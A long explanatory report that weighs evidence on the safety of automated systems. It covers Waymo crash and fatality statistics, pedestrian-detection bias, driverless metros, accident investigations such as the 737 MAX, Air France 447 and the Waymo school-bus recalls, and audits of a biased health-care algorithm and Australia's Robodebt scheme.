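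Waymo and IIHS both count crashes regardless of who was at fault, so their totals already include any harm of this kind. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo cars 40% less often than they did with human-driven cars, although the margin of error just includes no difference. Waymo cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often. Rear-end collisions are the company's largest remaining problem and make up nearly half of its injury crashes.

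### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

If deaths occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in N miles is e^(−rN). This chance falls to 5% when rN reaches about 3, so N miles without a death give 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/N. The American average is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need about 250 million death-free miles to show that it was at least as safe.

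Waymo has driven more than that distance, but not without deaths, and each death raises the distance required. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 with one death and 6.3 with two. With two deaths, the required distance would be about 525 million miles.

Westword counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by late August 2026. In the first, in January 2025, a human driver struck an empty Waymo from behind in standstill traffic. NBC Bay Area described it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car, since the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a safety driver at the wheel. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reports that another vehicle then hit the motorcyclist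 and fled.

In the third case, in Dallas, an SUV hit a man who had walked into the road, and he fell into the opposite lane. Police told CBS that a Waymo then hit him, while the company said he struck the left rear of its car, which had slowed to about 5 mph (CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*). The count may since have risen, as a November collision involving two Waymo cars left one person with life-threatening injuries (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*).

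Nobody has found Waymo at fault in the three deaths. If they are excluded for that reason, a fair comparison would also exclude every human driver who was involved in a fatal crash without causing it, which would lower the human benchmark.

Counting every vehicle involved in a fatal crash is easier. In the IIHS data, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had 1.1 fatal crashes in the study's 50 million miles, and average drivers would have had none about a third of the time. Over 271 million miles, the expected number is six, and Waymo had two. Average drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. This is encouraging but falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and Waymo says it has not driven enough to test fatalities separately.

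Crash counts also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone, such as Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), in the Bulgarian newspaper Sega, reports that California barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways in November 2026. Three of the cars had driven into an active construction zone, and a day later another appeared to try to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market. Three cars entering the same construction zone looks like a correlated error. None of the crash rates above covers freeways.

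### The average driver or a sober one?

The human benchmark includes people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. IIHS's president, David Harkey, mentioned impairment, drowsiness and lapses in attention when he announced the study's results. These faults are closer to noise than to bias, because they make the same person's driving vary from one day to the next. A machine could avoid them even if its judgement were no better than that of a person at their best.

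Waymo's advantage over sober, attentive drivers is uncertain because nobody has good measurements of how much driving is done by everyone else. Researchers know roughly how many crashes involve alcohol, but not how many miles people drive after drinking. If impaired or inattentive drivers covered 10% of the miles and had half of the crashes, the other drivers would crash at 56% of the average rate. Compared with those other drivers, Waymo's advantage would shrink from 68% to about 42% for reportable crashes and from 95% to 91% for serious ones. If impaired or inattentive drivers instead covered 20% of the miles and had 80% of the crashes, Waymo would have about 28% more reportable crashes per mile than the other drivers but still 79% fewer serious ones. Drink and distraction alone are therefore unlikely to account for the result for serious injuries.

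Simulations give a more direct comparison. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the position of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. In 2022 it reported that the software avoided 75% of these collisions, compared with 62.5% for a modelled human who was unimpaired and always watching the danger. The company now gives 82% for its software. On these figures, the software avoids more of these collisions than even an ideal driver, but its advantage is much smaller than it is over average drivers, who are seldom so attentive. However, Waymo built both the simulation and the model of the human.

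*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used human ride-hail drivers, whom robotaxis most directly replace, as its benchmark. It found that test cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers did in San Francisco, but it had data on only about a million driverless Waymo miles. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25 million miles. It found that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so better brakes and newer safety features explain little of the difference.

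The average driver is the right benchmark for estimating whether a city would have fewer injuries if driverless taxis replaced a cross-section of its current traffic, but not for a sober person choosing between driving home and calling a Waymo. Nor is it the right benchmark for a city choosing between robotaxis and stricter enforcement of drink-driving laws.

### Supervised cars and unpublished mileage

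Most automation on the road is much less capable. In Level 2 systems, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch constantly and be ready to take over. This gives the driver the monitoring job that Bainbridge warned about, and according to IIHS, many drivers trust the systems too much.

The evidence that partial automation prevents crashes is weak. In 2024 IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, examined Nissan and BMW cars and found no convincing sign that it made them safer. Automatic emergency braking has a much better record, cutting crashes into the car ahead by about half. Like the F-16's rescue system, it leaves the person in control until the last moment.

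A manufacturer can report an impressive crash rate for a system that doesn't make driving any safer. Suppose people have one crash per million miles on freeways and four on city streets, and do 40% of their ordinary driving on freeways. They average 2.8 crashes per million miles. If they use the system mainly on freeways, which then make up 90% of its miles, its average will be 1.3. The system will appear to prevent more than half of crashes even though it has no effect on safety. Drivers may also take over when a situation looks difficult, so their skill makes the system look safer than it is.

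Individual crashes are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In October 2026 a Tesla travelling at about 70 mph killed a 71-year-old man crossing a freeway in Vallejo, California. The driver told police the car was in its self-driving mode (Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026)). The car braked and swerved before the impact, but it is unclear from the police account whether the software or the driver did this.

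Waymo is the only company to publish enough mileage to estimate how often its fully driverless cars crash. Teoh and colleagues judged 50 of Cruise's crashes and 10 of Zoox's to be possibly reportable, but crash rates can't be calculated from these counts without the miles driven. Cruise's driverless cars were the main contributor to 22% of their crashes and Waymo's to 16%, but this difference is too small to mean much in samples of this size.

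Jang used the other companies' reports to study what kinds of crash their cars have. In serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars struck the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle struck them from behind, whereas the ratio for human-driven cars is one to one. The pattern was similar without Waymo, though that estimate is very uncertain. But a company's cars could have this favourable mix of crashes and still crash far more often than human drivers do. The good results are therefore evidence about Waymo's system, and other companies would need data from their own miles to support the same conclusion.

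### Which pedestrians the software sees

A driverless car could reduce injuries overall and still protect some people less well than others. For their 2019 paper *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern tested standard image-recognition models on street scenes. On average, the models were about five percentage points less accurate at detecting pedestrians with darker skin. Time of day and partly hidden pedestrians did not account for the gap.

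Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues tested eight newer pedestrian detectors in *Bias Behind the Wheel*. The detectors' miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. A 2023 draft also reported a gap of about 7.5 points between people with darker and lighter skin, but the later version identifies age as the main problem. The detectors could miss more children because children are smaller or because street photographs contain fewer of them to learn from.

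These research models analysed single camera images. A Waymo car also uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and depends much less on a person's visual appearance. The car's sensors also record each pedestrian many times in succession. The studies show that a disparity can arise in one component, but they cannot establish whether any commercial car hits children or darker-skinned people more often.

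Crash data cannot yet show whether driverless cars protect some groups of pedestrians less than others. Waymo reports seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where the benchmark predicts 93. If five of the seven had involved one group and two had involved another of equal size, both groups would be much safer than before, but the first would have two and a half times as many injuries. Even if both groups faced the same risk, a split at least that uneven would occur 45% of the time, so nobody could tell whether the difference was due to chance.

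Driverless cars are compared with human drivers, who can treat pedestrians differently by race. In a 2015 field experiment in Portland, Oregon, Tara Goddard, Kimberly Kahn and Arlie Adkins had Black and white men wait at the same crossing. Twice as many cars passed the Black men before one stopped, and the Black men waited 32% longer than the white men. The experiment used only six pedestrians at one crossing, but it measured what drivers did. Repeating it with driverless taxis would be a better test of equal treatment than waiting for enough injuries to compare.

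### Driverless metros

Trains have run without drivers for much longer than cars have. Kobe in Japan opened an automated line in 1981, and Lille in France followed in 1983. Dozens of cities now have metros with no staff on board, where computers start and stop the trains, control their speed and work the doors.

A driverless train has a far easier task than a driverless taxi. It does not steer, no other traffic crosses its track, and the signalling system tracks the other trains and keeps them apart. Many lines also have doors along the platform edge that keep people off the rails. Engineers can therefore specify nearly every situation in advance, and the software does not have to predict what a cyclist will do.

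Driverless train lines still have occasional accidents. In 1993 an automated train in Osaka failed to stop at the end of its line and hit the buffers, injuring more than 200 people. In Yokohama in 2019, a broken wire kept the command to change direction from reaching a train's motors, so the train set off backwards and hit the buffers, injuring at least 14. A passenger on a driverless line in Shanghai died in 2022 after becoming trapped between the train and the platform doors. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, an empty train under manual control went the wrong way on a line that normally runs without drivers and hit an automated train, injuring more than 200 people.

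These cases give no accident rate, and they are hard to compare fairly with conventional metros. Automated lines tend to be newer, and when Paris converted its oldest line in 2011 and 2012, it also installed platform doors. Any later fall in deaths on the track could be due to the doors alone. Many trains with drivers also brake automatically if the driver passes a red signal, so they already have protection against the most dangerous human error.

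## What accident investigations found when automation failed

After a serious accident, official investigators use flight recorders, software logs and witnesses to reconstruct events second by second. This can show why a particular crash happened, which crash rates cannot. Investigators' reports describe several ways automation fails, and the differences matter to anyone thinking of replacing a person. In some accidents the machine made a mistake that an ordinary pilot or driver would almost certainly have avoided, while in others the machine was right and people made the mistake.

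### A false reading with the power to act

The engines of the Boeing 737 MAX sit higher and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which tends to raise the nose when the wing is already at a steep angle to the air. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS. When a sensor showed that the angle was too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

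On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. The sensor fed MCAS, an automated flight-control system, which began pushing the nose down a few minutes after take-off from Jakarta. The captain raised it again with a switch on his control wheel, but five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS pushed the nose back down. This happened more than 20 times. He then gave control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea. All 189 people on board died.

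The 2019 final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, named nine contributing factors. These included a repair shop's miscalibration of the sensor. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, made it depend on a single sensor, and assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a malfunction within seconds. This assumption followed industry guidance, but a US congressional inquiry reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic.

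Less than five months after the Lion Air crash, the same software brought down Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 and killed 157 people. Just after take-off, one sensor's reading jumped to about 75 degrees while the other showed about 15. This crew knew about MCAS and cut the power to the tail's electric motor, as Boeing had advised. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail with the manual wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American and French investigators later objected that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance, including their control of speed.

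A pilot flying without MCAS would have been very unlikely to keep lowering the nose as it did. Although nearly all the pilots in the experiment by Mosier and colleagues shut down a healthy engine because of a false alarm, a pilot who lowers the nose and sees the ground approaching has a reason to stop, and the instruments on the other side of the cockpit were working. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they cut the power to the motor and reached Jakarta.

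Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it cannot move the tail farther than the pilots can counter by pulling back.

### Contradictory orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had cut off the main telephone lines and disabled a visual conflict warning on his radar. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to call him, but could not get through.

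The controller noticed the conflict between the Russian and cargo aircraft 43 seconds before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, signalled the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The controller could not see these signals and repeated his instruction. The Russian crew followed it, so both aircraft descended and collided near Überlingen, killing 71 people.

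The automated instructions were correct in this case, and the crew made the fatal decision. But the German investigation bureau, the BFU, concluded in 2004 that the crew had no clear rule to follow. Their operations manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional instrument. Other documents gave TCAS priority, and the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. Two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people had nearly collided in much the same way in January 2001.

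In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules to require pilots to follow a TCAS order even if a controller says the opposite. The case for always preferring the machine is unusually strong here because TCAS coordinates both aircraft, whereas a controller speaks to one crew at a time and works from a radar picture that is several seconds old. Engineers also changed TCAS to reverse its orders more readily when one aircraft moves the wrong way.

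If autopilots had carried out both orders, the two aircraft would probably have missed each other. The new rule still relies on pilots to obey, and the European radar data showed that many obey late or not at all.

### An abrupt handover

Air France Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because it no longer had a reliable speed reading, and the computers dropped the protection that normally prevents a stall. The captain was resting, so the two co-pilots suddenly had to fly the Airbus A330 by hand at 35,000 feet, at night and in turbulence.

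The procedure for this fault was mostly to hold the nose at a known angle and leave the engines at a known setting. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled within about a minute. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. Correct speed readings returned after about a minute, yet the co-pilot mostly kept the nose up, and the aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

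France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its 2012 final report that the crew never understood that they had stalled. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The stall warning was also misleading. The software treated the wing-angle readings as invalid at measured speeds below 60 knots, so the warning stopped when the stall was at its worst. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed reading rose and the warning started again.

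A person made the fatal mistake, but the handover made it much more likely. A crew already flying by hand would have known the nose angle and engine setting to hold. The co-pilots could move the controls but could not work out what the aircraft was doing, which fits the later finding by Casner and colleagues that understanding fades faster than hand-eye skill. Still, the handover did not make a crash inevitable. The BEA examined 13 other cases in which similar aircraft lost their speed readings in cruise, and all of those crews kept control.

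Designers can make such a handover less abrupt. The computers on Flight 447 still had good data on nose angle and engine power, so an autopilot could in principle have held both steady while the crew worked out which instrument had failed. Some newer Airbus aircraft can substitute an estimated speed when the measured one becomes unreliable.

### Situations the designers left out

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It never classified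 her as a pedestrian, because Uber's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because false alarms had been making its cars brake unnecessarily. If braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the system was designed only to slow the car gradually and sound a warning. By then it was too late to avoid the impact by braking, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

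The F-16's rescue system also waits to avoid false alarms, but its designers calculated the last moment at which a pull-up would still work. Uber's delay could continue until it was too late to avoid a crash, so safety depended on the test driver. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety management, including its failure to guard against the complacency that comes from supervising automation.

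An attentive driver would probably have avoided this crash. Tempe police calculated that such a driver could have stopped about 43 feet short of Herzberg. The Volvo's simpler built-in emergency braking might also have prevented the collision, but Uber had disabled it while its own software was driving. In simulations by Volvo, the built-in system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

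Engineers from the consultancy Exponent, whose analysis appeared with a law firm's report commissioned by Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. It had also lost track of the woman, although her legs were visible to one of the cameras. Pulling out of traffic is a sensible response to a minor side impact, but the design did not include a check for a person underneath. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Human drivers do not always stop either, and the driver who first hit the woman left the scene, but his case did not involve failing to notice a person under the car.

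### One error across a fleet

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin repeatedly drove past buses with these signals on. In a letter to Waymo, Austin's school district counted 19 cases since the start of the school year (Austin ISD, 2025). In one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

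NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The company had programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the road.

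The school bus fault was in the software of 3,067 Waymo vehicles, whereas a human driver who misunderstands the rule endangers only the children on one route. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the August release. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman points out that new failures of this kind would undermine safety claims based on miles driven with older software.

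Waymo installed a software correction between 5 and 17 November; no authority could correct 3,000 human drivers in 12 days. On 20 November the school district complained that five of its 19 school bus violations had occurred after the company's assurance of 5 November, and concluded that the update was not working. That conclusion was premature. The last violation occurred on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, three days before installation finished, so the cars involved may not yet have received the new software. Waymo announced a recall in early December (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). It said the correction was sufficient and declined the district's request to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school.

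Later cases are much better evidence that the problem remained. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists cases on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, by which time the district had counted 24 violations. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another on 25 March.

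The January case had a different cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

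Five human drivers at the scene made the same mistake and passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. The software had correctly stopped the car, but the remote worker, who was supposed to correct its errors, wrongly told it that it didn't need to stop. Waymo could reduce this risk by allowing remote workers to tell a car to keep waiting for a possible school bus, but not to tell it to pass. Cars would then sometimes block traffic behind an ordinary bus.

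### Whether the correction worked

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of the recall, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The regulator said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not yet reached a finding.

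The correction may have reduced incidents even though most of them came after it, because the faulty release was in general use for only about two months. If there were 10 incidents in those two months and 15 in the next ten, 60% would have come after the correction, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to 1.5. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post, reports that NHTSA marked the total as confidential, so nobody outside the agency and the company can calculate the actual rates.

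Waymo's reply is also hard to assess. The months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation. But every school bus in Austin has cameras, so a long period of term time without citations would be good evidence of improvement there.

It is also unclear whether Waymo's cars are worse than people at this task. Of the more than 7,000 violations Austin's school district had issued at the time of its count, 24 were for Waymo's cars, or about 0.34%. If Waymo's cars make up less than 0.34% of the traffic that meets these buses, they break the law more often than other vehicles do. Koopman roughly estimates that they are perhaps ten times worse than human drivers, while Waymo told reporters it was confident its performance was superior. Neither has published a count of encounters with the buses, which is needed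 to settle the question.

The district's police say about 98% of people who received one of these violations in the first semester did not receive another. Comparing individual drivers with a whole fleet is unfair to Waymo, since different cars committed many of its violations. But the cars run the same software, so the company could in principle have used the first violation to prevent all the others.

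Problems also recurred in construction zones. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 after some had entered closed ramps and roadworks, and the November incidents that led California to bar its cars from freeways came after corrective measures (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. An earlier recall covered cars that, on faster roads, might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

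School buses, roadworks, hand signals and floods are unusual situations that change the ordinary rules of the road. A human driver can often work out what to do from general knowledge, such as why workers with cones are there. Waymo has had to correct its cars' behaviour in each situation separately, and until it corrects an error, every car with the same software can repeat it.

### A backup with the same fault

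Safety engineers often protect a critical computer by adding a second one that takes over if it fails. This gives no protection against a correlated error, such as a fault in software that both computers run.

Software at Britain's air traffic control company, NATS, failed on 28 August 2023 while processing a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that crossed British airspace. The route included two navigation points with the code DVL, one at Devils Lake in North Dakota and the other at Deauville in France. When the software searched for the point where the flight left Britain, it matched DVL to Devils Lake, which produced a route that left British airspace before entering it.

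The software could not resolve the contradiction and shut itself down to avoid passing unsafe data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same flight plan and shut down in the same way. Both had failed within about 20 seconds. NATS said the system had processed more than 15 million flight plans since 2018 without encountering this combination.

Controllers could still see and direct aircraft, but staff had to enter flight plans by hand, so NATS sharply restricted the number of flights. An independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority, completed in 2024, found that the failure had disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers. Recovery was slow partly because the engineer on call could not restart the system remotely and had to travel to the site. NATS did not ask the software's manufacturer for help until more than four hours after the failure.

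A clerk would probably have known that a flight on its way to Paris was not about to pass over North Dakota, and one who got stuck would have set that plan aside and gone on to the next. But clerks could not have handled a normal day's traffic nearly as fast as the computer, and flights were cancelled because people had to do its work. The shutdown did at least fail safely, since nobody was hurt. A better design would have rejected only the faulty plan, or used backup software that a different team had written.

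### A fleet waiting for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at junctions across the affected area, in some cases blocking traffic, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, which is also the rule for human drivers. Waymo said the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But a car sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm its assessment of the situation, and the power cut caused so many requests at once that the answers came late. Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

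In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, each car needs one minute of help every four hours, and ten remote workers provide it. If the requests come at random times, an average of three or four cars need help at any moment, so ten workers seem more than enough on an ordinary day. But if a power cut makes 200 cars ask at once, when they most need help, there are too few workers and the last car waits about 20 minutes.

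Human drivers make mistakes at dark junctions and sometimes cause crashes, but they do not all stop and request help from the same office. The remote workers were a backup for each car's software. Like the backup computer at NATS, they failed because one condition affected everything that depended on them. More cautious software would have made this worse by sending more requests.

### What case reports leave out

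Investigators study failures that someone noticed. Austin's school bus cases came to light mainly because the district's buses had cameras, while Koopman notes that the reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to see a violation. In December 2025, NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably gone unreported, given that Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The same violations could go unrecorded in a city whose school buses have no cameras.

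Case reports also do not show how often a failure happens, and outsiders usually lack the mileage data to work it out. Even Cruise, which had all the data, could give only a tenfold range. It estimated in its recall filing that a collision like the one in San Francisco, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Without a fix, a company driving a billion miles a year would expect 10 to 100 such collisions annually.

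Accident reports don't cover the accidents that were prevented, whether by automation or by people. The Waymo fleet that drove past school buses also had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but investigating the school bus incidents could not have revealed this.

Judgements about what a person would have done are also less certain than the reconstructed sequence of events. Investigators usually imagine an alert, competent person who faces only this emergency. But the co-pilots of Flight 447 were qualified and the safety driver in Tempe was employed to pay attention, and they still failed. The right comparison is with how often ordinary people would have failed in the same position, which cannot be estimated from a single accident.

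The 737 MAX shows why it matters how often a fault occurs. After the first crash, analysts at the FAA, the American aviation regulator, estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over several decades without a software change, even if 99 in 100 crews responded correctly. They based this on what was known about the fault and the expected size and life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying with new instructions to pilots while Boeing worked on a correction, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

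## Audits and public inquiries into automated decisions about people

A hospital or welfare office can make the same mistake about thousands of people before anyone sees a pattern. Audits and public inquiries are two ways to look for such patterns. In an audit, researchers or journalists test a system against data on the people it has scored. In a public inquiry, an appointed commission or committee calls witnesses and demands documents. The best-known cases have quite different causes, and in some the software was not the main one.

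### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so software ranks patients by how much care they are likely to need. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one of the most widely used tools, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

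At the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. People who see doctors less often receive fewer diagnoses, so these counts are more likely to understate illness in Black patients than to exaggerate it. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

The software did not use race. Its fault was that the designers had trained it to predict patients' medical costs for the next year as a proxy for their health needs. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, perhaps because they found it harder to reach a doctor, trusted doctors less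 or received worse treatment. An accurate prediction of cost therefore ranked them below white patients who were no sicker. The software would also have passed the calibration test that Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, if the tester had compared predicted costs with actual ones.

The audit's best-known figure is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the top 3% from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They used each patient's actual illnesses in the year the score was supposed to predict. No software could have had that information in advance, so the figure is a better measure of the disparity's size than of what a repair could achieve.

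To test a fix, the researchers trained new versions of the algorithm on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% of patients when the algorithm predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic illnesses that flared up. Changing the target made the algorithm worse at finding expensive patients, since the top group's share of all costs fell from 16.5% to 12.1%, but the group's share of active chronic illness rose from 10.5% to 14.8%.

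Doctors could have corrected the original scores but did so only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of score.

The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then changed the target to a mixture of health and cost and left the rest of the method alone. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The fault was clearly repairable, but the researchers described the new version as work in progress. Both results come from stored data and do not measure any change in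 patients' care.

### Averaging a year's income

Finding the flaw in the health software required a research team with access to hospital records. The error in Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, was visible in a single case. The scheme used no machine learning, only arithmetic that a clerk could do on paper.

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated process to find people who had received too much in social security. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme for the later inquiry, points out in *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, that this method assumes steady earnings all year.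 Many people who work irregular hours do not earn steadily, and neither do students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

Suppose someone earns A$1,200 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and then claims benefit for 13 fortnights while earning nothing. Their income for the year is 13 × A$1,200 = A$15,600, an average of A$600 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. The person truthfully reports no income while on benefit, but the system assumes they earned A$600 every fortnight and treats that amount as undeclared earnings. If each dollar above A$100 reduces the benefit by 50 cents, the system calculates an overpayment of A$250 a fortnight and a false debt of A$3,250.

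Averaging can also understate someone's income while on benefit. But the scheme looked only for overpayments, so the errors it acted on tended to disadvantage the claimant.

When the system found a discrepancy, the recipient had to explain it, and the government treated anyone who failed to do so as owing the money. Some of the alleged overpayments went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so people could have to search for payslips several years old. The government collected the debts by cutting later benefits and taking money from tax refunds and bank accounts. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach of the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at at least A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some may have been overpaid, but averaging could not establish who or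 by how much.

The government had many warnings. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by a financial regulator, describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Whiteford raised the averaging problem in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. A tribunal repeatedly rejected averaged debts on appeal, and Beach notes that the government also had legal advice that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. A successful appeal could cancel one person's debt, but officials kept applying the rule to everyone else.

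The former judge Catherine Holmes led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which began work in August 2022. The commission heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents, according to the preface to its report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the commission also linked the scheme to at least three known suicides.

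The victims had already sued, and in 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of A$112 million on top of refunds and cancelled debts. The inquiry then uncovered evidence about what officials had known, and the claimants appealed. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, as the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, announced in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*.

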